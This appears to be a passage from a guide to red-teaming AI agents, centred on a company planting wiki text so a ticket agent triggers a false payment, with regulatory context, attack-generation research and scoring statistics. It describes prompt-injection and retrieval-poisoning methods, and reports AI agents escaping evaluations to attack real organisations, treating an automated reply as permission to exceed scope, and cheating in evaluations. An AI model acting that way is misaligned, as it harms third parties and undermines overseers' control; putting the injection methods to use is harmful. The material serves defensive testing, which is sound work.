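Some attempts are better made on a copy of the system, where the team can open hundreds of test tickets without disturbing anyone. But nobody defends the copy, and it may contain fewer competing wiki pages, which would make the planted one easier to retrieve. Marlpit could use the copy to estimate how often the agent follows the page, then make a few attempts on the live system.

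If the testers have no reasonable way to continue on their own, the control team can give them information or access, which the regulation calls a leg-up. The test plan lists possible leg-ups, and the report must disclose the ones used.

If the defenders detect the testers early, the testers can still resume the attack, which the European Commission calls "catch-and-release". If someone at Marlpit finds the planted page in the second week, the control team can record the detection, ask that person to keep quiet and let the testers continue with another page. The regulation allows attackers and defenders to cooperate openly during the attack only as a last resort.

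The control team agrees beforehand on what will stop the exercise:

- An agent changes a real customer's record.
- A marker turns up in a system outside the scope.
- A test payment gets past the block.
- An employee follows the planted text in real work.
- The defenders find activity that the attacking team can't account for.

The control team stops an agent by disabling its service account or disconnecting its tools. Telling the model to stop is unreliable because the model is the component under attack and may not follow the instruction.

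The regulation also requires testers to have "scope and date kill switches". An attack program can check the date and shut itself down, but planted text can only state an expiry date, and nothing ensures that a model will act on it. Marlpit therefore needs a scheduled job that restores the original wiki page on the agreed date and a filter that withholds marked passages from then on.

### Cleaning up

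The attacking team first saves its evidence somewhere the company's agents can't search. The final report will probably quote the planted text, so if someone saves the report to a shared folder, the document assistant may index it and retrieve the attack again.

The team then removes what it planted, in this order:

1. Restore the wiki page, close the test tickets and disconnect any stand-in tool or agent.
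2. Update the index and clear cached copies of the planted text.
3. Delete summaries and agent memories that came from it.
4. Remove the fake records and test payee, close the warehouse login and replace any passwords or keys that the team saw.
5. Repeat the original searches and tickets to check that the planted text no longer appears or affects the agents.

If the team cleared the memory before removing the planted page, an agent could read the page again and save a new note. Searching for the marker will find exact copies but miss a note that repeats the idea in other words, so the team should also check every memory entry that an agent created after retrieving the marked page. If the software doesn't record where memories came from, Marlpit may have to restore a copy of the memory from before the exercise, which would also erase genuine notes made since.

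Restoring a backup after a test can bring back tools installed during it, and the EU regulation requires procedures for this. A wiki backup taken during Marlpit's exercise contains the planted page, so the control team should label that backup and list what to delete if anyone restores it.

### Joint review and retest

After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what happened, and the attackers and defenders review it together. This is a form of purple teaming, which the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) defines as collaboration between the red and blue teams. Under the EU regulation, the attackers must submit their report within four weeks of the end of the attack. Within ten weeks, the defenders must submit theirs and the two teams must replay the attack.

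In the replay at Marlpit, the teams should trace the planted text through each search result, message and tool call, noting any alerts along the way. The defenders may discover that the ticket agent logged the change to a customer's record but not the page that prompted it, in which case they would know to log the page next time. The teams can also try steps they had no time for earlier, such as planting the text in a ticket.

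Marlpit then assigns each problem to someone who can fix it. Remediation plans under the regulation include a root cause, and "the model followed the text" is rarely sufficient. The agent could also edit every customer's record, which Marlpit can change without waiting for a better model.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, a report on recent tests, recommends checking that remedies work in practice, though the regulation doesn't require a retest of each fix. Full TIBER-EU tests normally take place three years apart, which is too long to wait when a supplier can replace a model at any time. Marlpit can retest a single link soon after fixing it by starting just before that link. The team should use new wording as well as the old, in case the fix blocks only the original text, and check that genuine tickets still get through.

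### Exercises on Microsoft's assistants

*Living off Microsoft Copilot*, a 2024 Black Hat talk by Michael Bargury of Zenity, shows why researchers turned to attacks from inside. In a "halftime score" in the slides, Bargury listed as successes getting Copilot to identify its user and, from a compromised account, bypassing software meant to prevent leaks of sensitive data. He listed initial access and data theft as failures. A second tally added automated, personalised phishing to the successes.

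Halfway through the talk, Bargury described Copilot as closed to outsiders but "a free-for-all" inside. He spent the rest of the talk on ways in from outside, including email, so the earlier failure was not his final result. EchoLeak later confirmed that an outsider's email could be enough to get in.

Two years later, Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (August 2026) described a red-team exercise that also started from one compromised employee account. The red team used Copilot to hide sign-in alerts, identify executives and write to the chief executive in the employee's style. The chief executive clicked a link that let the red team take over a second account. Copilot then found a pending transfer of $247,500 in the chief executive's mail and drafted a request to change the bank details. In the simulation, the finance team sent the money.

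Copilot did only what the account in use was allowed to do. The attackers gained privileges by taking over the chief executive's account, and they hid no text in documents. Barracuda accepts that the assistant creates no new privileges but argues that it makes an attacker faster. That seems likely, though the company doesn't report timings, the number of attempts or a comparison with an attacker reading the mail by hand. It also doesn't give the Copilot version.

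Barracuda, which sells email security, says in its article that two of its products would catch this attack, but reports no test of them. Its researcher Daniel Avulov gives advice that depends less on buying a product in IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test*, where he says that the attack patterns remain the same and that defenders should use the monitoring data they already have. A company can test its monitoring by checking whether its defenders learn of a new mail rule that hides sign-in alerts.

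Blueinfy's *[Case Study] Threat Simulation of AI Agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio* describes the security consultancy's review for an unnamed client that already had controls in place. The testers began by building their own agents from connectors that the client's policies allowed, so they did not disrupt agents in daily use. Some of the test agents had legitimate instructions that an attacker could override through a message, while others were malicious by design.

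The testers sent users' emails, attachments and employee feedback to an outside server. They also found MCP tools that required no login and gave access to contract finances. Users could see little of how a shared agent was set up, so they had no easy way to spot a malicious one.

This approach suits a company that lets employees build agents, because it shows what the rules permit. It shows less about the agents a company already runs, which may have different instructions and tools. Blueinfy sells such assessments and doesn't report success rates or whether defenders noticed anything. Its findings make good test cases for Marlpit but can't show how likely each problem is.

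### What the testing standards cover

Unlike the financial rules, which cover running a secret test on a live company, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers agents. According to *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a third-party summary, the guide has 12 categories of threat, including knowledge-base poisoning, memory manipulation and attacks between agents. One of its tests checks what else a deliberately compromised agent's credentials can reach, much like the low-privilege start at Marlpit.

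| | Cloud Security Alliance guide | EU regulation | TIBER-EU | CBEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Binding for selected financial companies | Authorities choose whether to adopt it | Regulators select firms, and others can ask to take part |
| Target | AI agents | Systems behind critical or important functions | Systems behind critical or important functions | Systems behind important business services |
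| Setting | Isolated test environment | Live systems | Live systems | Live systems |
| Secrecy | None in the summary | Defenders don't know | Defenders don't know | Only the control group knows |

The EU regulation supplements the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance. According to ECB (2025) guidance for supervisors, only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, and they take precedence over TIBER-EU, the ECB's framework. Any organisation may follow TIBER-EU voluntarily, so it is still useful to other companies. Its older documents call the control team the "White Team", but the ECB has since changed the name to match DORA.

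None of the financial schemes is an assumed-breach exercise by default. Under the EU regulation, testers are expected to enter, move through and leave the company's systems, and can be given access to help them if they can't advance. CBEST puts more emphasis on starting inside the network. Its guide says simulating highly privileged insiders lets firms test internal controls, where defences may be weaker than at the edge.

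The EU regulation covers whatever technology supports a critical function, so a bank whose agent handles payments would have to list the agent when that function is in scope. This applies even though the regulation and its annexes never mention AI. The TIBER-EU framework's account of its purpose and adoption doesn't mention AI either, nor does the CBEST guide's description of its roles and phases.

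But the regulation doesn't require testers to attack such an agent through planted text. They need at least three scenarios, and only one may be based on a forward-looking threat that current intelligence doesn't support. A planted-text scenario may fit best as that one, since threat reports contain so little about attackers planting text in company documents. The regulation also sets minimum experience for outside testers but doesn't require any knowledge of AI.

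UK Finance (2026), a trade body, reports that the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for CBEST tests and for STAR-FS, a related scheme for a wider range of firms. The scenarios would focus on attacks that disrupt several firms at once and leave less time to respond. This suggests the tests would simulate attackers who use AI, so a bank could complete one without anyone examining its own AI agents.

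A company that wants to test its agents can use the Cloud Security Alliance's attack categories and adopt the control team, secrecy and clean-up from the financial rules. Marlpit's plan already needs both.

### Does assuming a breach overstate the risk?

A manager at Marlpit might object that the exercise begins by handing the attacker something that a real one would have to steal. The objection is right about one possible misreading of the result. The overall risk along this route is

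P(false proposal) = P(attacker gets the login) × P(false proposal | attacker has the login)

and the exercise tests only the second factor. Suppose that an attacker has a 5% chance of getting a warehouse login in a year and that the attack then works 40% of the time. The yearly risk is 2%. A report that presented the 40% as Marlpit's risk would overstate it 20-fold.

The first factor is hard to estimate, but it may not be tiny. In 13 CBEST assessments in 2025, testers used passwords that staff had left in spreadsheets and open file shares, and exploited help desks that barely checked who was calling. These were important financial firms, which probably spend more on security than a pump distributor. The Bank of England also lists malicious insiders among the most common scenarios in these tests. This doesn't show how often insiders attack, because threat intelligence providers create the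 scenarios and the firms approve them. However, a dishonest warehouse employee would already have the login.

The exercise can also understate the second factor. A real attacker may have more than a few weeks, can wait for a new model or feature, and doesn't have to avoid real customer records. Leg-ups raise the result, as does a starting account with more rights than most employees have. Marlpit should therefore choose an ordinary account and state in its report what help the control team gave.

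The result is useful even without a good estimate of the first factor. If the warehouse login can lead to a false payment proposal, Marlpit can compare the cost of fixing that link with the cost of making every login harder to steal. Fixing the link would also protect against an insider.

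## Using AI agents to carry out the emulation

Repeating Marlpit's tests by hand after every change is slow, and software can do part of the work. If the team lets the software make more of the decisions, it may discover more, but it also becomes harder to control.

### Three levels of automation

A fixed playbook, like those MITRE has been preparing for chatbots, consists of steps that a person wrote in advance. When test inputs are generated automatically, the team sets the goal and where the attacker's text enters, and a model writes many versions of that text. A planning agent receives an objective and a starting position and chooses the steps itself.

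| Approach | Coverage | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed playbook | Only the steps that someone thought to write | Same steps and text every time, though the tested model may respond differently |
| Automated generation | Many wordings for one route | Good if the team saves the texts, since a new round will produce different ones |
| Planning agent | Can include routes that nobody listed | Poor, because two runs may share few steps |

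A team can combine agents and playbooks. When an agent finds a new attack route, the team can turn the log of that run into a playbook for retests.

### "Autonomous Adversary"

In a study published in May 2026, Mamun and colleagues tested how well agents attack a conventional network. They built an isolated Windows network around Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing logins and permissions across a company. The agent started with access to one computer and had to read a protected file elsewhere, then remove its tools. The first scenario was a chain of nine tasks, and the second had ten and required more moves between computers.

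They compared three modes:

- **Expert-defined:** a person supplies the list of tasks and a check for each.
- **Self-scaffolded:** the model writes its own list.
- **Fully autonomous:** the model gets only the objective and its starting point, and has to map the network before planning.

A second copy of the same model judged whether each task had succeeded. The table gives tasks completed out of tasks listed:

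| Model | First scenario: expert / self / autonomous | Second scenario: expert / self / autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9, 10/20, 16/20 | 6/10, 4/20, 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9, 19/20, 5/20 | 6/10, 8/20, 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9, 6/13, 2/10 | 5/10, 2/15, 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3/9, 5/9, 4/11 | 4/10, 2/11, 3/11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 1/9, 2/10, no result | No results |

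Three models finished the first scenario in 17 to 33 minutes when given an expert's plan. None finished the second, even with the plan.

The results for the other two modes are hard to compare because each model wrote its own task list. In the first scenario, Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 tasks but never reached the protected file. Opus 4.5 completed 19 of 20 and read the file by a different route after failing to get the administrator's credential that its plan called for. All the figures come from the best of several runs, so a team that runs an agent once should expect worse results. The researchers report checking the judge's verdicts by hand only for the expert-defined runs.

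Agents struggled mainly to run commands on the right computer, to obtain and reuse credentials, and to tell partial output from success. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes on a single search for credentials and found none. It then carried on as though it had them, trying an old password that the next computer rejected. On a live network, such a login attempt could lock an employee's account or alert the defenders for reasons unrelated to the attacker the team is imitating. DeepSeek's low scores partly reflect errors from the service that hosted the model.

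The study provides little evidence about attacking systems like Marlpit's, because its target contained no assistant to mislead and no retrieval store to poison. Writing a wiki page that a search will return and another model will follow is a different skill from those the study tested. Mamun and colleagues also left the question of whether ordinary monitoring would detect their agents for later work. They recommend combining agents with close expert oversight.

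### The UK's network-attack tests

Newer models are much better at attacking conventional networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that in spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, would say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them. On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a hardened simulation of a company network with no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI told the models only to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

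Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. Its median time was 15.4 hours, and its median cost was $168.

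Differences in token use may explain part of the contrast with "Autonomous Adversary". GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, while the longest run that Mamun and colleagues tabulated used about 1.25 million. AISI has found that raising token limits changes how difficult a task agents can solve. The May study therefore shows what late-2025 models did with relatively few tokens, and its results aren't an upper limit for a team starting now.

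Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy's own limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one set of Windows protections. A router misconfiguration let the models reach internal systems directly, so they began from something close to an assumed breach, though without a login. The network ran automated protection on its computers but had no defenders, human or AI. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. This limit matters a great deal for emulation, which is supposed to test whether defenders notice an attack.

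Haigh also expects openly downloadable models to reach similar ability during 2027. If he is right, Marlpit's attacker with one warehouse login could use such a model to plan attacks skillfully, and a planning agent would be a reasonable way to imitate that attacker. But the goal in Zero Energy was again control of Windows systems, so the result doesn't show how well these models would attack a ticket agent through the content it reads.

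### Generating text that redirects an agent

Research on automated generation comes closer to Marlpit's problem. In August 2026, Zhu and Yang, in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, tested a method called TrajRed, which trains one model to write text that leads another model's agent astray. It learns from how far each attempt got, as well as from whether it succeeded. The progress score is

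*R* = *M* / *K*

where *K* is the number of tool calls in a known path to the attacker's goal, and *M* is how many of them, counted in order from the first, the agent made. Suppose the path at Marlpit is to change a dummy record, message the finance agent and propose a payment. An attempt that produces the first two but no proposal scores 2/3, while a plain success rate would record a failure.

TrajRed starts from six general templates, such as a false notice that the task has changed. A model rewrites a template for a particular task, and software runs the target agent on the result. The versions that get further become the preferred examples in training, which gives more weight to larger differences in progress.

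The tests used AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the target. TrajRed's attack success rate averaged 41.8%, compared with 34.9% for the best earlier automatic method and 21.3% for the best fixed template. These averages give equal weight to four groups of tasks, although one group had 82 test cases and another had 14. If every case counts equally, TrajRed's rate falls to about 29% and the earlier method's to about 25%, which narrows TrajRed's lead from about 7 percentage points to about 4.

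One of the fixed templates succeeded in 50% of the cases involving Slack, the workplace chat service, but in none of the banking cases. A playbook that uses only one wording could therefore easily miss a weakness that another wording would expose.

Partial progress was also common. In one Slack case, a fixed text got the agent through five of six steps, reading the messages in every channel but never posting them to the attacker's website. Marlpit would want to fix that before someone found better wording. However, the score recognises only one path to the goal. Attacks by another method, RL-Hammer, succeeded in 19.0% of travel cases but averaged only 11.9% progress, so some must have reached the goal by a path the score did not count.

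These rates probably don't apply to the agents that companies use. Results varied widely even within the Qwen family. Only 0.1% of attacks succeeded against the smallest model, but it also completed only 10.2% of ordinary tasks, so it looks safe mostly because it can do very little. Training also requires about 33,500 runs of the target agent, because Zhu and Yang's procedure uses ten versions of each template for each of 559 training cases. Marlpit could do those runs only on a copy of its system.

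Zhu and Yang also reused the successful attacks as examples for TrajGuard, a second model that checks what tools return and what the agent proposes to do next. With TrajGuard running, TrajRed's success rate fell to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 54.0% to 52.7%. The comparison kept the attack method unchanged, so it doesn't show how well TrajGuard would work against attacks trained to evade it.

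Cato's researchers found the ReLeak flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot by using AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This is the one good example against a commercial product. It shows that agents can help find such flaws, but not how much effort they save, because the magazine doesn't report how many prompts the agents tried or how much of the work people did.

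### The testing agent as a target

A testing agent reads whatever the system under test sends back, which exposes it to the same weakness it is looking for. It also holds things an attacker would want, such as network access, attack tools and the keys to a paid model account.

In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 popular open-source testing agents. They assumed an attacker who controls only the target of the test and knows nothing about the tester. By making the target misleading, this attacker could run code in the working environments of all 12 agents. With ten of them, the attacker could also get some access to the tester's own computer, usually because parts of the software were poorly separated or had more permissions than they needed. The method worked even with leading models and did not require planting explicit instructions.

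Marlpit's team controls its own test pages, but a testing agent that explores the ticket system will also read text from customers and perhaps from a real intruder. If the intruder's text misled the agent, the intruder would gain a tool that the company had already authorised to attack its network.

Pasquini and colleagues argue that developers can't reliably prevent this kind of manipulation, so they design for an agent that has already turned hostile. The worker, the part that touches the target, holds no keys and can be thrown away after each test. A separate orchestrator keeps the keys and calls the model. All of the worker's network traffic passes through a gateway that permits only listed destinations, and only a person can change the list. They note that these limits also contain an agent that goes wrong by accident.

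### Tests that reached real organisations

Accidents of this kind happened several times in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes three cases:

- In July, Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, disclosed a breach by AI agents. OpenAI later confirmed that they had broken out of one of its internal cyber evaluations.
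- Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during evaluations, after a misconfiguration left a supplier's test environment connected to the internet.
- In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and accessed files that weren't public.

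On 28 July, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Mythos 5 accounted for most of those ten runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

Ten of the 122 runs, about 8%, went wrong. If each run independently had that chance of going wrong, a team would see ten clean runs in a row about 43% of the time (0.918¹⁰). Good behaviour in a short trial is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe to connect to a live network.

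In each of these cases, a model could reach live systems from a test and went beyond what the test called for. AISI then used a simulation that affected no real systems to study whether GPT-6 Astra would exceed the scope of its task, with the model's cyber safeguards off. GPT-5.5 never completed an out-of-scope attack on the software supply chain, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

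GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed it was in a simulation. The finding still shows that a written scope does not work as a boundary and that an automatic reply is a bad substitute for a person.

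### Limits that the agent can't change

The first step is to isolate the network. On Marlpit's test copy, the worker should have no route to the internet, and only the orchestrator should contact the model's supplier. Someone should check this from inside the copy with an ordinary script before any agent starts, because even careful organisations get it wrong. Anthropic's supplier had left the internet on. Zero Energy also contained a configuration mistake, but AISI ran those tests with the internet off, so the models gained only a better starting position in a simulation.

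The isolated area shouldn't contain the exercise's own paperwork either. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that could read the control team's notes might reach the objective without attacking anything, and the team would record a weakness that doesn't exist.

Software outside the model has to enforce the scope. The gateway can block every address except the systems under test, but it can't predict what those systems will do next. Marlpit's ticket agent would be on the permitted list, and a testing agent could use it to change records or message other agents. So the holds on record changes and the block on payments have to stay in place even when the gateway works perfectly.

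A person must also be able to stop the test by closing the gateway and cancelling the agent's credentials. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, so an agent started in the afternoon would still be working the next morning. Someone has to be on duty overnight, or the software should pause the run when nobody is. The software should also refuse requests for permission until a named person answers. Limiting the time and tokens for each step would also end the fruitless loops that Mamun and colleagues saw.

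An agent that writes its own text is also a problem on the live system, because the authorisation has to specify the planted text and nobody can approve text the agent hasn't written yet. The team can instead let the agent plan and write freely on the isolated copy, then pick out the attempts that got furthest and have the control team read them. The approved texts go into a fixed playbook, and only this playbook should run against the systems that Marlpit's staff and customers use.

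## Scoring the exercise

A fixed playbook lets Marlpit repeat the same attack and count the results. Before the first run, the team has to choose what to count, because a success rate can mean several things.

### Six measures

| Measure | What Marlpit records |
|---|---|
| Stage success | Runs that pass a step, out of the runs that reached it |
| End-to-end success | Runs that put the test account in the approval queue, out of all runs |
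| Data or actions reached | Every record and tool that the planted text got an agent to use, even in runs that fell short of the goal |
| Time to detection | From the first action that left a trace until a defender recognises an attack |
| Time to containment | From detection until the attack can go no further |
| Loss of normal service | Genuine tickets that the agents fail, delay or refuse because of the test or a new control |

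Combining these into a single number, as managers often want, can hide the result that matters most. Suppose the team tests five routes to the approval queue with 20 runs each. Four routes never work, and the fifth works twice. The overall success rate is 2%, but the route that an attacker would use works 10% of the time. Testing another five routes that never work would halve the overall rate without making Marlpit any safer.

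In a weighted scorecard, good marks for fast detection can cancel out a false payment. Marlpit should report each route separately and give the worst outcome on each.

### Twenty runs at Marlpit

The team runs the wiki attack 20 times on the test copy, with a new ticket each time. The search returns the planted page in 12 runs. In 6 of those, the ticket agent follows the page's instructions, changing the dummy customer record and messaging the finance agent. The finance agent proposes the payment in 2 runs.

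| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs that passed | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search returns the page | 20 | 12 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| Ticket agent follows it | 12 | 6 | 50% | 21% to 79% |
| Finance agent proposes the payment | 6 | 2 | 33% | 4% to 78% |
| Whole attack | 20 | 2 | 10% | 1% to 32% |

Each of the first three rates is conditional, because it counts only the runs that got that far. Multiplied together, they give the overall rate:

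12/20 × 6/12 × 2/6 = 2/20 = 10%

The interval covers the true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. The team would see two or more successes in 20 runs only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were about 1.2%, and two or fewer equally rarely if it were about 32%. Marlpit therefore can't tell from 20 runs whether the attack works once in 80 attempts or once in three.

The finance agent's row is the least certain because only six runs reached it. The team could learn more about that link by sending the finance agent a hundred test messages from the stand-in agent than by running the whole attack another 20 times.

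The conditional rates also help predict what an attacker would gain by skipping a step. If the attacker puts the text in the ticket itself, the search no longer matters, and the overall rate would be 1/2 × 1/3, or about 17%. This assumes that the ticket agent follows tickets as readily as wiki pages, which the team should test.

#### More than one attempt

An attacker who fails can open another ticket. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten is

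1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The uncertainty carries over. At the two ends of the interval for the overall rate, the same calculation gives about 12% and 98%.

Real attempts may not be independent. Ten tickets that rely on the same page share its wording, which may or may not work on the model. Suppose half of all possible wordings work 20% of the time and the other half never work. The average success rate is still 10%, but ten attempts with one randomly chosen wording have only a 45% chance of succeeding at least once (½ × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.45), compared with 65% for independent attempts. A defender who notices the first ticket might also stop the other nine. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than 65%.

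The same problem affects the 20 test runs. If they all use one wording, the interval describes that wording and not the attack in general. The questions in *Prevented is Not Protected* shared planted passages in groups of ten, so it computes its intervals by resampling whole groups instead of single questions. Marlpit could use five wordings with four tickets each and record which wording each run used.

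#### What a clean retest proves

Suppose Marlpit changes something and none of the next 20 runs succeeds. If the change did nothing and the true rate is still 10%, this would happen 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). With no successes in *n* runs, the highest rate still compatible with the result, at one-sided 95% confidence, is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of 20 runs succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 14%, which is higher than the rate the team measured before the change. To rule out a rate of 1%, the team needs 299 runs without a success, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is 0.05 or less. If one run succeeds, it needs 473 runs in total.

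A 1% success rate could still be too high, because the planted page stays on the wiki and genuine tickets may cause the system to retrieve it without any further effort from the attacker. If the attack has an independent 1% chance of succeeding on each such ticket, the chance of at least one success over 100 tickets is about 63%.

Marlpit can run hundreds of tickets on the copy overnight. But repeating a test is a poor way to gain confidence in a fix made in ordinary code, such as a check that rejects unknown payees. The code treats the same input the same way every time, so the team should read it and try unusual inputs rather than send one message 299 times.

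### What attack success rate leaves out

A defence can stop some attacks and cause other failures. *Prevented is Not Protected*, which Chahana Dahal and Zuobin Xiong published in October 2026, measures both by saving four answers to every question, one for each combination of a clean or poisoned retrieval store with the defence on or off. Everything else stays the same.

These are their results for a version of the TrustRAG filter. The counts are answers, out of 100, that contain the attacker's false answer:

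| Retrieval store | Without TrustRAG | With TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| One planted passage per question | 60 | 60 |

The unchanged 60 conceals a lot of movement. TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 responses and introduced it in 20 others. Dahal and Xiong express this as

*N* = *P* − *J*

where *P* is the share of questions on which the defence prevents the false answer, *J* is the share on which it introduces one, and *N* is the net reduction. Here *N* is zero. A vendor could still truthfully say that the product stopped a third of the successful attacks, since 20 of the original 60 disappeared.

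They also warn against scoring a defence by comparing the effect of poisoning with and without it. Poisoning raised the count by 43 without TrustRAG and by 31 with it, but the apparent improvement of 12 comes entirely from TrustRAG doing worse on the clean store.

#### Mentioning a false answer and endorsing it

The counts above come from searching each response for the attacker's words. That method also counts a response that mentions the false answer in order to reject it. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 responses that had changed, they confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the system had mentioned the false answer without endorsing it.

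The researchers then had a language model judge whether each response endorsed the false answer. TrustRAG cut the number of endorsements from 35 to 11. On a second set of questions, which defence did better depended on the scoring method. TrustRAG did slightly worse than KeywordAgg, a defence adapted from RobustRAG, when the researchers counted words (46 against 42), but much better when they counted endorsements (7 against 20).

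The judge is fallible too. In a check of 95 responses, it agreed with human readers on 64, disagreed on 5, and marked 26 as uncertain. With a clean store, it also marked the correctness of 147 of 200 TrustRAG answers as uncertain. The study therefore shows that TrustRAG reduces endorsement of false answers, but does not establish how much less useful it makes the system.

Two other findings bear on how Marlpit should test a fix:

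- Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence made things worse. On the first set of questions, endorsement of the false answer rose from 35% to 61%.
- Detectors that look for unusual differences between retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 false answers with one planted passage per question. With five, they caught none of 96, probably because planted passages filled every place in the results and left no genuine ones to differ from.

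The main tests used Llama-3-8B, a small and fairly old model, and adapted versions of the defences, so the numbers may not apply to current products. Marlpit can still use the method by running the same tickets for each proposed fix, with the clean page and with the planted page, and with the fix on and off. The clean runs measure the loss of normal service, and the planted runs should vary the number of pages.

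Dahal and Xiong also report that their software at first saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's answers, a mistake any team could make. When they restored the full text, the count of false answers with one planted passage rose from 23 to 60. They had kept the raw records, so they could correct the error without repeating the experiment.

### The same result under different definitions

Published success rates differ partly because researchers count different events. Marlpit's 20 runs would produce these headlines under definitions from work described earlier:

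| Definition of success | Used by | Marlpit's result |
|---|---|---|
| The planted text reaches the model | Solanki and colleagues | 60% |
| Average progress along a known path | Zhu and Yang | 23% |
| Every stage of the attack works | *AgentWorm* | 10% |
| At least one attempt in ten works | *When Context Gets Root* | Goal reached, if the first ten runs include a success |

The 23% is an average over 20 runs. Two runs made all three tool calls on the path to a proposal, four made two of them, and the other 14 scored zero, which gives (2 × 1 + 4 × 2/3) / 20.

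Korn counts only questions that a system answers correctly when the store is clean, so ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks. If Marlpit's ticket agent handled only 16 of the 20 tickets properly with the clean page, and both successful attacks were among those 16, its attack success rate would be 2/16, or 12.5%. But systems with different clean accuracy are then scored on different questions. Korn's debate system answered only 56.6% of questions correctly with a clean store, so its attack success rate excludes the other 43.4%.

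Korn also used a language model to classify the answers, but when the model classified a system as having noticed a contradiction, it was right only about 48.5% of the time. Marlpit can avoid much of this trouble because its final event is a queue entry, which a program can check without interpreting text.

### What a benchmark can say about one company

Each test in AgentDojo, the public test set that Zhu and Yang used, combines an ordinary task, an attacker's goal and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a bank statement or calendar entry. The tasks cover banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. A tester can measure how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent still finishes the ordinary task.

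This makes it useful for choosing between models. Marlpit could run two candidates for its ticket agent on the same tasks and reject one that follows planted text far more often than the other. It would also have to compare how well they do their ordinary work, because a weak agent can look safe.

A low score may also reflect a weak attack. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Zhu and Yang's method succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best earlier automatic method against the same model. They note that benchmarks such as AgentDojo, InjecAgent and WASP often use fixed or hand-written text. They also mention two newer benchmarks, τ-bench and TheAgentCompany, which are closer to a real job because they involve company policies and longer tasks. However, both mainly test what an agent can do rather than how it resists an attacker.

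A benchmark can at best give a rough idea of how readily the model follows planted text once it has read it, which is one row in Marlpit's table. It doesn't account for the ticket agent's ability to edit every customer record, or for the two pages that compete with the planted one in search results. The benchmark designer chooses where the planted text goes, while Marlpit's search returned it only 60% of the time. A benchmark also has no security staff who might notice the attack.

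### Logs that link a page to a payment

To score stages at all, the team needs records that join them up. Darapaneni and colleagues call such a record decision–action lineage, an auditable chain from the source data through the decision to the action, with an entry for each handover between agents. For one run at Marlpit, it would contain:

| Link | What to record |
|---|---|
| Document | Page, version and last editor, plus the search that returned it and its rank |
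| Model decision | Model version, the full context with the source of each passage, and the complete output |
| Delegated identity | Who opened the ticket, which account the agent used and what limits it passed on |
| Tool call | Tool, values, result, and the record or queue entry that changed |

Every entry needs the same run number. Without it, an investigator would have to match entries by time, which fails when the ticket agent handles several tickets at once. The identity row needs special care, because an investigator can't tell that the request began with the warehouse login if the log records only the ticket agent's service account.

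A complete log can show that the planted page was in the context when the model called a tool, but it doesn't prove that the page caused the call. To check, the team can run the same ticket several times with the page removed and see whether the model still makes the call. The model's own explanation of its choice is weaker evidence, since it is just more text from the same model.

Attackers may also tamper with the logs. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes a hostile tool that poses as a system monitor and tells the agent to clean up "temporary debug logs". Attackers can also add false events to mislead an investigation. Marlpit should therefore send the logs to a system that its agents can write to only through software that adds entries and can't change or delete them. Full contexts will contain customer data and staff mail, so few people should be able to read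 them.

#### Microsoft's guidance for investigators

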